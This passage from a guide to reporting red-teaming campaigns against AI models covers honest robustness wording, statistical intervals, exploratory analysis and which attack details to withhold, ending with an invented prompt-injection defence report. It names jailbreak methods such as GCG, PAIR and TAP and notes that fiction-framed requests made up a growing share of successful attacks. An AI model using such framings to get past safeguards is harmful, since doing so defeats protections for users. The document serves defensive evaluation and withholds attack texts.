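After a long run of failed attacks, the accurate wording is "no success found by this attacker within this budget", with the attacker, the number of attempts and the version of the system named. Calling the system "robust" can mislead readers even if the report includes every number. For example, Mazeika and colleagues trained a model against GCG, which then succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat. The training helped less against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR and TAP, and calling the model robust would hide that difference.

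| Tempting wording | Accurate wording |
|---|---|
| The assistant is robust | No success found by these three attackers in 300 attempts |
| The defence doesn't affect ordinary use | It newly broke 1 of 100 tasks; the upper 95% bound is 4.7% |
| Performance on held-out data | Performance on cases that no decision had used |
| The two methods are equally good | The comparison was inconclusive |

The last row comes from the AIDE² study, which compared an agent found by a search with one designed by people. Over three runs each, they averaged 0.780 and 0.782, and the researchers called the comparison inconclusive. Nearly equal averages from so few runs can't rule out a difference that matters.

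The team should also label each interval as nominal or adjusted. A nominal interval is calculated as if the team had planned a single analysis of independent cases. An adjusted interval corrects for a violation of those assumptions, such as repeated looks at the scores or scenarios that share a trick. The team should name each correction and any known problem left uncorrected, because an interval adjusted for related scenarios may still not account for the decision to stop. Tava, for example, called the intervals nominal after departing from the planned end of the runs.

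An analysis is confirmatory if the team registered it before seeing the data it uses, and exploratory otherwise. Hu and Tang, for example, expected more validation cases to reduce inflation in loops that start from a competent instruction. With the four planned runs per setting, the p values were 0.12 and 0.69. After seeing these results, they added four runs per setting and later chose how to combine the two stages, which gave p values of 0.010 and 0.033. Hu and Tang disclose this sequence and call the combined values exploratory; without that disclosure, a reader would take them for two confirmed findings.

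Exploratory results still belong in the report, since they often suggest what to test next. If Tava had left out the later comparison of attacks of similar length, the main result would have looked more certain.

### What to withhold

Developers may object that such a report helps attackers. Working attack texts do help them, and so does the name of a trick that still succeeds. Even a number can help a little, because an attacker who learns that the first success came after 200 tries has a reason to keep trying.

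Every item in the table can be reported without the text of an attack. Tava kept the attacks, answers, preference pairs and trained models private, and published numerical summaries. These show, for example, that requests framed as fiction or thought experiments rose from 14% of successful attacks in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. This helps defenders see where to look but tells attackers little, since the framing is well known.

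Withholding the texts prevents readers from checking the labels. Tava used an automatic classifier with no human audit, so outsiders can't tell how many of the counted successes were real. A team that withholds its texts should let an independent reviewer read a sample in confidence and publish the judge's error rate. It can also publish hashes of the files.

Mazeika and colleagues released their behaviours and code, but removed details that could help someone cause harm and published only hashes of the copyrighted texts they tested for. This much openness suits a shared benchmark, because other researchers must be able to run it. A company hardening one product has less reason to publish its scenarios, particularly the test split, because developers could then train later defences on it.

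The danger to users justifies withholding attack texts and delaying the details of a weakness until someone has fixed it, but not hiding the number of rounds, the rejected candidates or the reason for stopping.

### A completed report for the invented example

Suppose the team in our example, where all the numbers are invented, stops after round nine. It had registered a patience of six rounds, which supports a bound of about 5% on the success rate per idea if the attacker words each idea five ways. A defence was accepted only if it repaired at least five validation scenarios and broke none. During the rounds, the team learned only whether each candidate had met this rule. Two outside readers checked every success the judge reported, without knowing which version had produced it, and the report counts only the successes they confirmed.

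| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Departures from the registration | One. The provider withdrew the first attacker's model after round 5, so the next attacker started a round early |
| Reason for stopping | Exhaustion of improvement: rounds 4 to 9 brought no attack success and no accepted defence |
| Search effort | 9 rounds, 36 candidates, 450 attack attempts |
| Result of the last six rounds | No success found by three attackers in 300 attempts (60 ideas); upper 95% bound of 4.9% per idea |
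| Use of the splits | Validation: 24 scorings (the original and 23 candidates). Benign gate: 36. Test and benign test: one each for the original and final versions |
| Validation ASR | Original 12%, final 5%; seven scenarios repaired, none newly broken |
| Test ASR | Original 13%, final 8%; seven scenarios repaired, two newly broken |
| Reduction in test ASR | 5 points; nominal 95% interval −1 to 11, adjusted for related scenarios −6 to 16 |
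| Accepted candidates | One, in round 3 |
| Rejected candidates | 35: nine failed the benign gate, three failed the regression archive, 22 gained too little and one crashed twice |
| Best rejected candidate | Round 7: repaired three more validation scenarios and broke none |
| Benign test | One of 100 tasks newly broken; upper 95% bound 4.7% |
| Regression archive | The final version stopped all 21 archived attacks |
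| Seeds and reruns | One seed per attacker; no rerun of the whole campaign |
| Attempts per scenario | One in validation and test, so the ASR is ASR@1 |
| Judge's errors | In 200 transcripts labelled by people, it missed 1 of 20 successes and wrongly flagged 2 of 180 failures. In rounds 4 to 9, it reported four successes, all false alarms |
| Exploratory result | The share of test scenarios in which the assistant completed the owner's task despite the attack fell from 90% to 82% |

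The adjusted interval treats the ten test families as ten observations. The seven repairs came from three families, with four, two and one repair, and both new failures came from a fourth. Nothing changed in the other six. The average net reduction in failures is half a scenario per family, with a standard error of also half a scenario. On 100 scenarios, this is a reduction of 5 points with a standard error of 5 points. With only ten observations, the 95% interval extends about 11 points either way.

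A sceptical reader should start with the test scores. The seven-point gain on the validation split shrank to five points on unused tricks, and both intervals include zero, so the team hasn't shown that its defence reduces attacks that use new tricks. The team did measure a gain on the 100 validation scenarios, but it selected the defence on those same scenarios.

Exhaustion here means only that three attackers found nothing in 300 attempts. Eight of the 100 test attacks still succeeded against the same defence. The attackers had started from the search families and apparently never reached the tricks in the test families. Each also tried only 20 ideas against the final defence, so the upper bound on any one attacker's success rate is still about 14% per idea.

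The lack of accepted defences after round 3 is even weaker evidence that no better one exists. Only five validation failures remained, so a new candidate had to repair all five to be accepted. The one that repaired three may have been a real improvement, but the team would have needed more validation scenarios to find out.

The benign result supports only the claim that the defence newly breaks less than 5% of ordinary tasks like those tested, which contained no attacks. The fall from 90% to 82% in the exploratory analysis suggests that the defence may sometimes discard a legitimate request along with the injected instruction, and the team should test this before deployment.

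The report gives the owner more reason to run another campaign than to trust the assistant. The team can add the successful test tricks to the next search split and collect new families for validation and testing. It can't reuse the old test families as a test, because everyone who has read the results knows where the defence fails.
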